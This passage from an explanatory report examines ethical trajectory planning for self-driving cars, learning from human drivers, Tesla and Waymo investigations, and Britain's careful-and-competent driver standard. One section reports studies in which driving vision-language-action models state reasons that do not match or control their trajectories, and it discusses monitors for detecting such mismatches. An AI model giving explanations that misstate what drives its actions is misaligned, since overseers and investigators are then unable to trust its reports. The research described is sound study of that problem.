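Other designers start from the car's duties to people. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes planners grounded in duties from those that combine ethical considerations through risk and cost functions. An influential design by Thornton, Gerdes and colleagues, from *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017), uses both ideas by treating duties as constraints and consequences as costs.

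In the example above, a duty never to expose a cyclist to a risk over 0.0035 would rule out the first trajectory before the planner weighed one person's risk against another's, however much it reduced the passengers' risk. A predicted collision probability is almost never exactly zero, so a car with an absolute duty not to endanger anyone could never move. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot problem". Someone therefore has to choose a number for the duty, such as 0.0035. The maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner is a constraint of this sort, except that the planner relaxes it when the car can't meet it.

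*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) sets out Ethical Valence Theory, which holds that every road user has a moral claim on how the car behaves. The car should try to satisfy these claims according to their strength, or "valence", and the harm each person faces. One simple way to apply this would be to multiply each person's risk by the strength of their claim. The second trajectory would then be preferable to the first if the cyclist's claim had more than twice the weight of the passengers'.

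Unlike adding up risks, the theory accounts for the possibility that a cyclist who gains nothing from the car's journey may have a stronger complaint about being endangered than its passengers do. But it needs a defensible way to rank people's claims. Ranking them by vulnerability, or by whether people chose the risk, would be compatible with the European rules, but ranking them by age or status would not.

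### Risk as other people see it

All the calculations so far use the car's own estimate of the danger. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this leaves out the uncertainty other road users face. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in. The software has the car's exact planned path and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't have that information and is less certain where the car will be.

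Their planner therefore estimates the risk of a collision with each nearby road user twice, once from the self-driving car's perspective and once from the other person's. An "egoistic" setting minimises the first estimate, an "altruistic" setting the second, and a "collective" setting their average. For the second estimate, the planner assumes that other people guess its planned path correctly on average, but with some uncertainty.

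The team simulated 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how uncertain the others were. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting other people better than the collective setting did.

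In one T-junction scene, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let the vehicle pass first. In a merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. Considerate human drivers do much the same. The collective car lost little progress. At the T-junctions, it covered about 52 metres on average, almost exactly as far as the egoistic car.

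The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers scored the planner with the same risk formulas it was minimising, so the results show that it lowered the risk those formulas calculate, but don't directly measure its effect on crashes. They also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because, as they acknowledge, models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. A car in real traffic would have to work out whether a particular driver had noticed it, which is another fact that no sensor measures.

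### Can the car know the risks?

The Munich planner's probabilities allow for uncertainty about what other road users will do next, but not for the chance that the software has failed to detect someone or has their position wrong. The planner can't calculate the risk to a child the software hasn't detected, so its ethical principles can't take her into account. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network and found that it often produced physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of its forecasts. They replaced its predictions with a simpler method. Unreliable predictions are most problematic for a threshold such as 1 in 10 million, because it is hard to check a network's estimates of such rare events.

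Both planners also leave out collisions between other road users. The Cruise car in San Francisco failed to allow for another vehicle hitting a pedestrian in the next lane, and a planner that distributes only the risk of being hit by the self-driving car would not have been designed to account for that danger either.

Geisslinger and colleagues reply that perfect solutions will probably never exist, and that this shouldn't stop anyone from starting. Their simulations offer some support, since a planner with rough risk estimates caused about half as much harm as one with none. Rough estimates seem good enough for keeping further away from a cyclist, but they are a much weaker basis for deciding that one person's risk of 0.003 is fairer than another's 0.004, because the error in either figure could be larger than the difference.

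### Should people who cause danger bear more of it?

The two main arguments for the responsibility principle are fairness and deterrence. The first is that someone who obeys the rules shouldn't bear the risk created by someone who doesn't. The second is that if pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always stop, some may step out in front of them on purpose. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that taking responsibility into account would discourage this.

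The planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. It compares each road user's movements with the area they could legally reach, and holds them responsible for any collision they might cause outside it. It gives every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility because its mass makes it dangerous. It also takes into account who had room to avoid the crash, so a driver who runs into the car in front is usually responsible.

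The case for the second is strong because it asks more of the people who create the danger. The first is more doubtful. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a careless pedestrian differs morally from one who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and that the car can't tell them apart. A child chasing a ball also leaves the area she could legally reach, and a planner that isn't allowed to weigh people by age can't easily make an exception for her. The car may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the self-driving car can't detect, and so looks irresponsible.

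Deterrence is also a weak reason for letting a car pass closer to someone, because pedestrians can't respond to a setting they don't know about. It would be safer to leave blame to the courts and use the discount, if at all, only between motor vehicles. Neither the paper nor the thesis tested the principle, since the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

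Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, object to how the Munich planner uses ethical principles. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo argue that the planner takes some of the principles out of context, and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The cyclist example supports this. Adding the principles together doesn't resolve the conflict, because the answer then depends on the weights. A Rawlsian who gives priority to the worst-off would not accept a weight of 0.35 for that principle.

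The survey is only a partial answer. About 80% of the participants were men, most were in their twenties and most were German. Their views varied so widely that Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. The three principles did describe people's thinking fairly well, as 81% of participants gave answers that fitted some set of weights without contradiction, compared with about 7% for random answers. But, as with the Moral Machine, describing people's opinions well doesn't make those opinions fair.

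The best reply is that every planner has such weights, and these are public. TUMFTM's open-source release, *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, lets anyone change the settings and rerun all 2,000 scenarios in about 48 hours. A regulator could use it to see who gains and who loses from a proposed set of weights. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial planner whose trade-offs are hidden in its cost function or training.

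### Has such a planner driven on public roads?

There is no public evidence that a planner designed to share risk among road users has driven in street traffic. In February 2023, TUM announced that it would test its software there on EDGAR, a research vehicle converted from a Volkswagen van (TUM, 2023). The thesis on the software, accepted in April 2024, still lists this test as future work. The planner developed by Tolksdorf and colleagues has also run only in simulation.

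One obstacle was speed, because the car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds. On a laptop, the prototype needed about 1.1 milliseconds to generate and check each trajectory, and another 1.6 to assess its risks and responsibilities. Comparing 100 trajectories would therefore take about 270 milliseconds, and predicting the movements of five other road users would add about 100 more. Faster code that processes many trajectories at once could probably bring this under 100 milliseconds, because the ethical formulas themselves account for only about 0.1% of the added computation. Most of the rest is spent estimating how likely each collision is and how badly it would hurt someone, and almost a quarter is spent assessing fixed obstacles such as road boundaries.

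## Can a car learn acceptable driving from people?

Somebody has to choose the weights for a planner that distributes risk, and somebody has to rank the rules in a rulebook. But much of what makes driving acceptable is unwritten. Traffic codes don't specify how far a car may creep forward at a four-way stop before it becomes pushy, or how long to wait behind a taxi while a passenger looks for a wallet. Drivers settle such questions all day, and a car with cameras can record how they do it. The main argument for learning from people is that they provide plenty of examples where there are no written rules.

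Developers can copy what drivers did, infer what drivers were trying to achieve, or ask people which of two drives they prefer.

### Copying what drivers did

The simplest form of imitation learning trains a network on pairs of sensor recordings and the trajectories human drivers then took. For each recording, the network proposes a trajectory, and the training software measures how far it is from the driver's and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After millions of repetitions, the network has learned ordinary habits, such as where to position the car in its lane and how early to slow down before a bend, but not the reasons for them. The recordings look the same whether a driver leaves a cyclist two metres of space out of consideration or by chance while daydreaming.

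Small errors can build up. A car that drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb gets a view that is rare in the recordings, because human drivers seldom drift that far. Its next action is therefore slightly worse, and the drift grows. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that these errors can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second, or 600 a minute, and gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it recovers from each mistake at once, the expected number of bad decisions in a minute is 0.06. If its first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it gets every decision wrong for the rest of the minute, the expected number is about 18.

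One remedy is to let the network drive, preferably in simulation, and have an expert show what it should do in the situations it gets into. Waymo's researchers tried another in *ChauffeurNet* (2018). They found that 30 million examples of good driving were not enough, so they altered recorded examples to push the car off its path, trained the network to return, and penalised collisions and leaving the road.

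A network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. In a well-known illustration, the training images include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, but it then fails to brake for a pedestrian when the light is off. Researchers call this causal confusion. The car's own recent motion can mislead the network in the same way, since a car that is slowing down usually keeps slowing down. The Waymo team hid this motion history in half of the training examples so that the network had to rely on cues such as stop signs.

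Recordings of human driving contain few dangerous moments. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very large collection includes few, and those mostly show what not to do. Good drivers avoid trouble early, so their recordings contain few last-second escapes to learn from.

Finally, the driver may have noticed something that the car's sensors missed. Suppose 100 recordings show a car approaching a parked van at 30 km/h. In ten of them, the driver glimpsed feet under the van and slowed to 10 km/h, but the feet don't show up in the camera images. A network that predicts the average speed will approach every such van at 28 km/h, which is far too fast when someone is behind it. Some networks predict several possible trajectories instead of one average, but they still can't detect whether someone is behind the van.

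Developers testing a car can also mistake similarity to a human driver for good driving. Hajieghrary and colleagues scored their rule-based controller separately on two rules that measured closeness to the recorded human's path. On those rules it averaged 10.1 percentage points below a replay of the human drive, though it almost matched the replay on the safety and traffic rules. No controller can beat the replay on the two closeness rules, because the replay is the recorded path. A car will therefore lose points on a benchmark that mixes both kinds of rule if it takes a different but good path past a parked lorry.

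### Working out what drivers wanted

Instead of copying trajectories, developers can look for the cost function that would make people's driving sensible. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. A common version assumes that people usually choose low-cost trajectories but sometimes don't, so that

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(−*J*)

where *J* is its total cost. In the invented example of the slow cyclist from the start of the report, staying behind cost 8 and overtaking cost 6 + *w*₄, where *w*₄ was the weight on rule-breaking. The odds of overtaking are then exp(2 − *w*₄). If 30% of recorded drivers overtake, *w*₄ comes out at about 2.85.

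Unlike copying, this lets an engineer read and challenge the weight, and the cost function can be applied to a road that nobody recorded. But the weight depends on which considerations the designer put into the formula. If 90% of drivers overtake, *w*₄ comes out at about −0.2, which would mean that drivers enjoy crossing the line. More probably, they dislike delay more than the other weights imply, or the formula omits something, such as the driver behind honking.

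The method also treats behaviour as evidence of values. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist because she misjudged the gap looks like one who doesn't care about cyclists. Even an accurate inference of drivers' values would include their impatience.

### Asking people which driving is better

People can recognise bad driving that they would struggle to define, and they can condemn a close pass even if they sometimes make one. Developers can use this by showing raters two trajectories for the same scene and asking which is better. A standard model turns the answers into scores:

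probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(*s*_B − *s*_A))

If 75% of raters prefer the wider pass, its score *s* is about 1.1 higher than the narrow one's. The developers train a network to predict such scores, then reward the planner for trajectories that score well. Raters can judge a near miss or an emergency swerve in simulation, so nobody has to perform one on a road.

A score of this sort doesn't show how strongly the raters felt or which of them disagreed. The 75% might come from raters who all found the choice fairly close, or from three drivers with strong views and one cyclist who felt just as strongly the other way. Raters watching a clip don't bear the risk, and may rate a car highly because its driving looks smooth. They also can't mark a car down for ignoring someone the clip doesn't show. So it matters who the raters are and whether they see the pass from the driver's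 seat or from the bicycle.

### Bad habits in the training data

A car can't reliably learn the rules by copying human drivers, because they often break them. Fewer than four in ten vehicles in the German motorway recordings obeyed every rule tested, and humans drove five of the six vehicles that passed the school bus in Austin. A developer can remove bad examples from the data, but someone has to define what counts as bad. To discard close passes, for instance, an engineer must decide how close is too close, so filtering the data still requires a written rule.

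In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles that it had deliberately programmed to copy a human habit, the rolling stop. The test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could drive through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The feature worked only if the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla issued the recall and disabled the feature with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

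A full stop at a junction gives a self-driving car and everyone else another moment to correct a mistake. Many drivers would defend rolling slowly through an empty junction, but a car that does this whenever its software detects nobody loses that protection when the software has missed someone.

The evidence about Tesla's more recent software is harder to interpret. On 7 October 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars with FSD. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The most common reports involved running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. In six crashes, a car ran a red light at a junction and hit another vehicle. At least some of the cars in the red-light incidents had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken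 action.

A car that stops correctly and then sets off on red might have misread the signal, perhaps by using one meant for another lane. Or it might have learned a misleading cue, such as starting when the cars beside it start. The published reports don't show which happened. NHTSA had 62 complaints by 3 December 2025, when it wrote to Tesla asking for records that could show this. For each crash, it asked how the software had classified the signals, whether that conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do.

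These cars also had human drivers, because the FSD versions under investigation are Level 2 systems. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the software gave drivers enough warning to intervene. Some reports described a lane change into oncoming traffic with little notice. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted it as one of three federal inquiries into FSD. NHTSA escalated a separate investigation that month, about poor visibility, according to the agency's summary. It does not appear to have upgraded or closed the traffic-violation investigation by early December.

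NHTSA (2026) opened a file on 9 October on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The evidence supplied with the petition is three videos, which don't yet establish a pattern. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that the agency has until around 21 January 2027 to grant or refuse the petition, and that videos from the service's launch in June 2025 also showed cars over the limit.

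Robotaxis accused of speeding in school zones may have the limit wrong, rather than be copying human drivers who speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to its earlier report that a Belgian safety group had found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. School zones make this harder because the lower limit may apply only at certain times.

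### Should a car speed and nudge as people do?

Waymo has faced the opposite complaint, that its cars were too timid. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had been making them more assertive, partly because a passive car can disrupt the traffic around it. If a car never edges into a gap, drivers behind may swerve round it, and other drivers learn they can cut in front of it.

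The best argument for copying how people usually drive is that others on the road rely on it to predict what a car will do. A car that behaves unusually can therefore be dangerous even when it follows the rules. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may run into the back of one that stops. The safety consultant who wanted cars to match the surrounding traffic made a similar point about speed.

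Those who favour the letter of the law can reply that custom is a poor guide to safety. A car at 35 mph has 36% more kinetic energy than at 30, however fast the surrounding traffic is moving. A person who habitually drives at 35 may also know when the local school finishes and slow down then, while a network trained on that person's driving may learn to drive at 35 without learning when to slow down. D'Amato and colleagues' democratic argument also applies, since a car that follows custom responds to a change in the law only after human drivers do.

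Much of this dispute comes from treating speeding and nudging as the same thing. A driver who creeps forward at a junction to show that she means to go is usually using discretion that the law allows her. People do this well and no statute describes how, so cars can usefully learn it from recorded driving. A speed limit is an explicit decision by a public authority, which can publish a tolerance if it wants one. It seems right, then, for cars to learn from people how to use discretion, but to take explicit limits from the law.

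On a fast road where everyone else is speeding, a car that keeps to the limit may create a hazard each time someone overtakes it. It can move to the slower lane, if there is one.

Assertive driving also makes perception errors more dangerous. A cautious car that mistakes a police roadblock for slow traffic waits behind it, while a more assertive one tries to overtake. No public evidence links Waymo's freeway incident to its efforts to make its cars more assertive, but a company that does this has more reason to make sure its cars recognise situations in which they must hold back.

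### Do models act on the reasons they give?

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates a short account of the scene and then produces a trajectory. The account might include, for example, that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk. If such accounts were reliable, they would make a learned planner's decisions much easier to trace, because an engineer could see which facts and norms the car had used and correct them.

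Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four of these models on 799 scenes from one collection and 349 from another. They kept the images the same but altered the text each model had written before producing a trajectory. For example, they changed "nudge left" for a truck blocking the right side to "nudge right" for a truck blocking the left. In other runs, they deleted the text.

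A model might react to any change of wording, so the researchers also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. They compared the remaining effect with how far the trajectory moved when they blanked out the cameras. The middle columns below give the two effects as shares of that movement. The last column shows how often the trajectory ended on the side stated in the model's text, counting only unaltered runs in which the text committed to going left or right.

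| Model and scenes | Changing the stated decision | Deleting the text | Went the way it stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first collection | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, second collection | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, first collection | About 0 | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, second collection | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, second collection | 19% | About 0 | 71 of 155 |

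AutoVLA's text usually described the direction of its trajectory correctly but had little influence on it. Deleting the text had more effect than changing the decision it expressed. One plausible explanation is that the text and the trajectory both follow from the same images and driving instruction, so they can agree without one affecting the other. The trajectory of Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, responded more to an altered decision, but the model's stated direction predicted its actual direction no better than chance.

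The coin-toss result may be somewhat unfair to the Alpamayo models. The researchers judged direction by which side the trajectory ended on, and these models often write about small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still finish on the right. But this can't explain all the mismatches, since the researchers also found some when they inspected the trajectories by eye.

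They then erased from the images the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections. Across more than 400 such cases, the models stopped mentioning the missing object, which is encouraging, but the trajectory didn't always change. After they erased a stopped truck, Alpamayo-1.5 switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left" and gave a new reason, but its path stayed roughly the same.

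*CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes a harsher version of the text experiment, which gave driving models contradictory written reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The models produced nearly identical trajectories as long as they still had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. The paper calls the written reasoning "functionally decorative". This fits the general pattern but is slightly too strong for Alpamayo-1.5, on which edited text had a modest effect. The Waymo imitation experiments also showed a reliance on recent motion.

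Training can make a driving model's stated reasoning more consistent with its actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) compared models trained with different rewards, testing them on driving data held back from training and using Google's Gemini to judge consistency. Rewarding accurate trajectories raised overall consistency by about 15% compared with plain supervised training, but the most accurate models were still among the most likely to give reasons that didn't match their actions. Pinocchio, a model trained for consistency, was the most consistent, and its trajectory error was only about 5% larger.

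That is a small drawback if the explanations become useful. But a judge that checks whether explanations match actions would also pass AutoVLA, whose explanations mostly matched the car's direction but had little influence on it. To show that a stated reason was the real one, researchers have to change the reason and check whether the car's action changes too.

While driving, a car could also check for mismatches between the model's written reasoning and its trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies such monitors and explains that they are hard to build because the reasoning refers to the scene ("pass the truck on the left"), but the trajectory is a list of coordinates. The monitor has to work out where the truck is before it can compare them. Even a good monitor would detect only disagreement between the two, so it could miss an error that affects both, such as when the model overlooks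 a child.

For now, an investigator should treat a model's explanation as a lead. A log of the rules a planner relaxed is better evidence, because the planner computed the logged figures while choosing the trajectory.

### Looking up the law

Language models can also work with traffic law directly. Manas and colleagues describe a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the laws that apply to the scene and uses a language model to interpret them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system retrieves the relevant law, and the model infers that the car should stop and generates an explanation in ordinary language. The system also distinguishes binding laws from advice.

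This approach is attractive because it keeps the law in a form that a lawyer can read. When a car crosses a state border or a legislature amends a rule, engineers can replace the text without retraining the network on new drivers. The US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles in 2021, which could give such systems an official source.

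But the system has to recognise the situation before it can look up the law that applies. If the software doesn't notice that the bus's lights are flashing, it may retrieve the law on overtaking stationary vehicles, and the model may reason correctly from the wrong law. The model's conclusion must then control the car, and the experiments above give reason to doubt that it will. The small models tested by Yoldas and colleagues had trouble before that step, often agreeing that a car had to stop for someone and then advising it not to.

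Retrieval therefore looks most useful for tasks that aren't time-critical, such as working out local parking rules or helping engineers find laws that their tests don't cover. Manas and colleagues describe Cai's system as experimental.

### Putting checks over a learned planner

None of these training methods guarantees that a car will obey a rule. *Commit2Drive* (2026) reviews ways to align a model's language with its actions and notes that they measure or encourage consistency, while guaranteed constraints mostly come from shields, which are rule-based programs outside the learned planner.

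The network proposes a trajectory, or several in order of preference. The shield uses the positions and speeds of nearby objects to estimate where they could be over the next few seconds, then tests each proposal against hand-written conditions. These might include the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, the edge of the road and the stop line at a red light. The car follows the first proposal that passes. The shield may also repair a proposal, for example by capping its speed. If no proposal passes, it triggers a fallback such as braking in the lane. Other designs apply the rules earlier, like the system that disables overtaking in no-passing zones.

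A shield can repeatedly override the network. Suppose the network was trained on drivers who follow 20 metres behind the car in front at 72 km/h, and the shield enforces the 43 metres from the worked example. The network keeps closing the gap and the shield keeps braking, which is uncomfortable for the passengers and confusing for the driver behind. The engineers can shorten the shield's distance, which makes the car somewhat less safe, or train the network on drivers who keep further back. If they do neither, the shield effectively controls how the car follows traffic.

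The shield also needs its own source of information. If it relies on the network it supervises for the colour of a traffic light, it will not catch a red light misread as green. The fallback can also be dangerous, as the Cruise car's attempt to pull over showed.

Shields work well for norms that someone has written down, but unwritten norms still depend on the training data. For example, a shield can stop a car from hitting a pedestrian at a crossing. But if the car has learned to edge towards her until she gives up and steps back, all of its trajectories may pass the shield's check.

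## What would a careful and competent driver have done?

A car that edges towards a pedestrian until she steps back may break no written rule, but most people would call it careless. Courts and regulators can judge such conduct by asking what a careful and competent driver would have done in the same situation. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses this comparison for self-driving vehicles. It requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that their use makes the roads safer.

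A list of rules isn't enough, because a driver can obey every rule and still be careless. Someone who passes a school at the speed limit while children are climbing out of cars is driving legally by that rule but falls short of the general standard of a careful and competent driver. But like other vague legal terms, that standard doesn't give the planning software an answer before the car moves.

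Human drivers already have to be careful and competent. The UK government (2022) reasoned that self-driving vehicles should therefore be as safe as a careful and competent driver, which is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. American regulators sometimes reason in the same way. In an earlier investigation of Waymo, NHTSA remarked that some of the company's cars had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid" (quoted in EVMagz).

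### How high should the standard be?

The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart considered three standards. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, lists them:

1. The vehicles should match a competent and careful human driver.
2. They should match someone who never causes a crash through their own fault.
3. They should be safer overall than the average person at the wheel.

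The second standard resembles the aim of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, that the car should never cause a crash. It requires little of the car when somebody else causes a crash that a good driver would prevent. A fleet could meet the third standard by driving excellently on most roads and carelessly around school buses, because the average would hide the difference.

Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Commissions therefore recommended that the transport secretary be required to publish a safety standard. Later that year the government proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one. The government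 kept its proposal and put it in the bill, according to the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle safety ambition consultation*.

The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, so the argument began again in 2025, when the government asked for evidence. Several respondents thought equivalence was unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one. Another respondent feared very cautious vehicles would provoke nearby human drivers into driving aggressively.

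In June 2026 the UK government proposed equivalence as the minimum. It argued that a higher standard would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits, and would go beyond the United Nations rules. It also repeated the industry's point about definitions, but this is a weak argument because the same document acknowledges that no clear definition of careful and competent driving had emerged either. The argument about delay is better, provided the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace.

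In six workshops that the transport department commissioned, people moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. A separate report by DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly increase support for self-driving vehicles.

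### Why behaviours and not a target?

One suggestion was to set a numerical safety standard, such as requiring the vehicles to crash some percentage less often than human drivers, or to match the safest tenth of them. The government decided against this for now. Britain has no large self-driving fleet, so for some years there won't be enough crashes or miles to show whether the vehicles meet such a standard. Crash rates also vary by type of road, and some police forces have had trouble with their records. Above all, officials have to decide whether to authorise a vehicle before it has a crash record on British roads.

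The draft therefore describes behaviours that an examiner can test on a track, in simulation or on the road. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane keeping, that of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

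Behaviour is easier to judge than statistics, but a good test drive proves less about software than about a person. An ordinary drive is unlikely to include a rolling roadblock, and a simulated one will include it only if someone thinks of it. Software also changes after the test. The prediction that led Waymo's cars to pass school buses was introduced in a later release, so a car examined in July 2025 might have behaved perfectly. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the transport secretary to monitor the fleet and publish a report every year.

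### The ten draft principles

In shortened form, the draft asks self-driving vehicles to:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
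9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design;
10. suit the territory where they operate.

A learner driver would know most of these principles, but the details go further. The sixth says that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would count against a car whose detectors miss children more often than adults. The eighth includes responding safely to instructions from authorised officials, which Waymo's cars failed to do when an officer was directing traffic.

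Under the tenth principle, if developers rely on comparisons with human drivers or on data from them, the data should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the traffic rules. A company that trained or tested its software on unfiltered recordings would struggle to meet this condition, since most of the vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke at least one rule.

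The draft doesn't rank the principles. A car that keeps to the speed limit when everyone else is speeding satisfies the first principle but may do worse on the fifth, and the draft leaves the transport secretary to weigh the two.

The government left out three subjects that respondents had raised. It considers the ability to drive without human monitoring to be implicit in the draft, and it prefers to deal with cyber resilience and explainability elsewhere. It also left seat belts, passengers' wellbeing, software updates, cooperation with investigators and sharing lessons from incidents to other parts of the regulations, such as the conditions of an authorisation.

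The third principle is about anticipation, which an examiner can't always see. A car that slows down outside a school may have allowed for children, or it may just be following the car in front. The examiner would need to see the software's predictions to tell which. This is a reason to include explainability in the test, even though human candidates don't have to explain every manoeuvre.

Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the government would seek the views of road users' organisations, safety groups and self-driving businesses. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The next day ITS UK, a transport technology association, supported the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response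 to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

### A model of a driver who never looks away

A developer can estimate what a careful and competent driver would have done by building a reference driver model, which simulates how an attentive person would respond to a particular conflict. Some earlier models gave every driver a fixed reaction time. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) explains that traditional methods tend to overestimate reaction times when a danger develops quickly and underestimate them when it develops gradually. It is also hard to decide when to start measuring the reaction time. If a car at a side road creeps forward and then pulls out, the danger doesn't begin at a single moment.

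Waymo's model, NIEON (for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), measures response time from the moment when the driver should first be surprised. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats a response as the result of surprising evidence building up, and suggests using the same idea inside the car's own software. In the side-road example, the driver first believes that the other car will wait. An analyst marks the moment when something contradicts that belief and the later moment when the evidence is complete. The longer the time between the two, the later the modelled driver responds. Waymo fitted this relationship to recorded human driving, using different statistics for different kinds of conflict.

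The modelled driver then brakes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, deceleration rises at 30 m/s² per second until it reaches 8.3 m/s², which takes about 0.28 seconds. The researchers also simulate braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, and Waymo counts whichever of the three manoeuvres turns out best.

That makes NIEON better than a real driver in one respect, because a real driver must pick a direction without knowing the outcome. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, also point out that no such driver exists, because nobody is always attentive. Before putting its software into driverless service, Waymo requires it to match or beat NIEON across groups of similar scenarios, though not in every variation. Applying the model to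 some scenarios still takes expert judgement.

Scanlon and colleagues tested both on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They put Waymo's simulated car in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In 16 cases the car still needed an emergency manoeuvre. It avoided 12 of those collisions (75%) and NIEON avoided 10 (62.5%). The car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The outside engineers who reconstructed the crashes didn't know what the reconstructions were for, which is reassuring, but the difference in collisions avoided is only two cases.

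In every simulation, NIEON started from the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen, so the two differed only in their emergency response. Scanlon and colleagues explain that they did this to measure that response separately. NIEON therefore can't show whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly.

### The Reference Driver

In June 2026 Waymo announced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it developed with Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The model applies active inference, a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep surprise low. For a driver, an unsurprising future is one in which the car makes progress, stays in its lane and doesn't hit anything.

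The first step is perception. Human eyes don't measure the distance and speed of the car in front directly, so the model works them out from how large the car looks and how fast its image grows, which psychologists call looming. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, the image grows at a rate of about

*w* × closing speed / *d*²

The simulated driver notices the car in front getting closer only when its visual angle grows faster than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.003 radians per second (an invented figure) and the car in front is 1.8 metres wide. The driver then notices a closing speed of about 0.7 m/s at 20 metres, but only notices at 60 metres once the closing speed reaches 6 m/s. If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s², the driver notices in about a tenth of a second at 20 metres and about a second at 60 metres.

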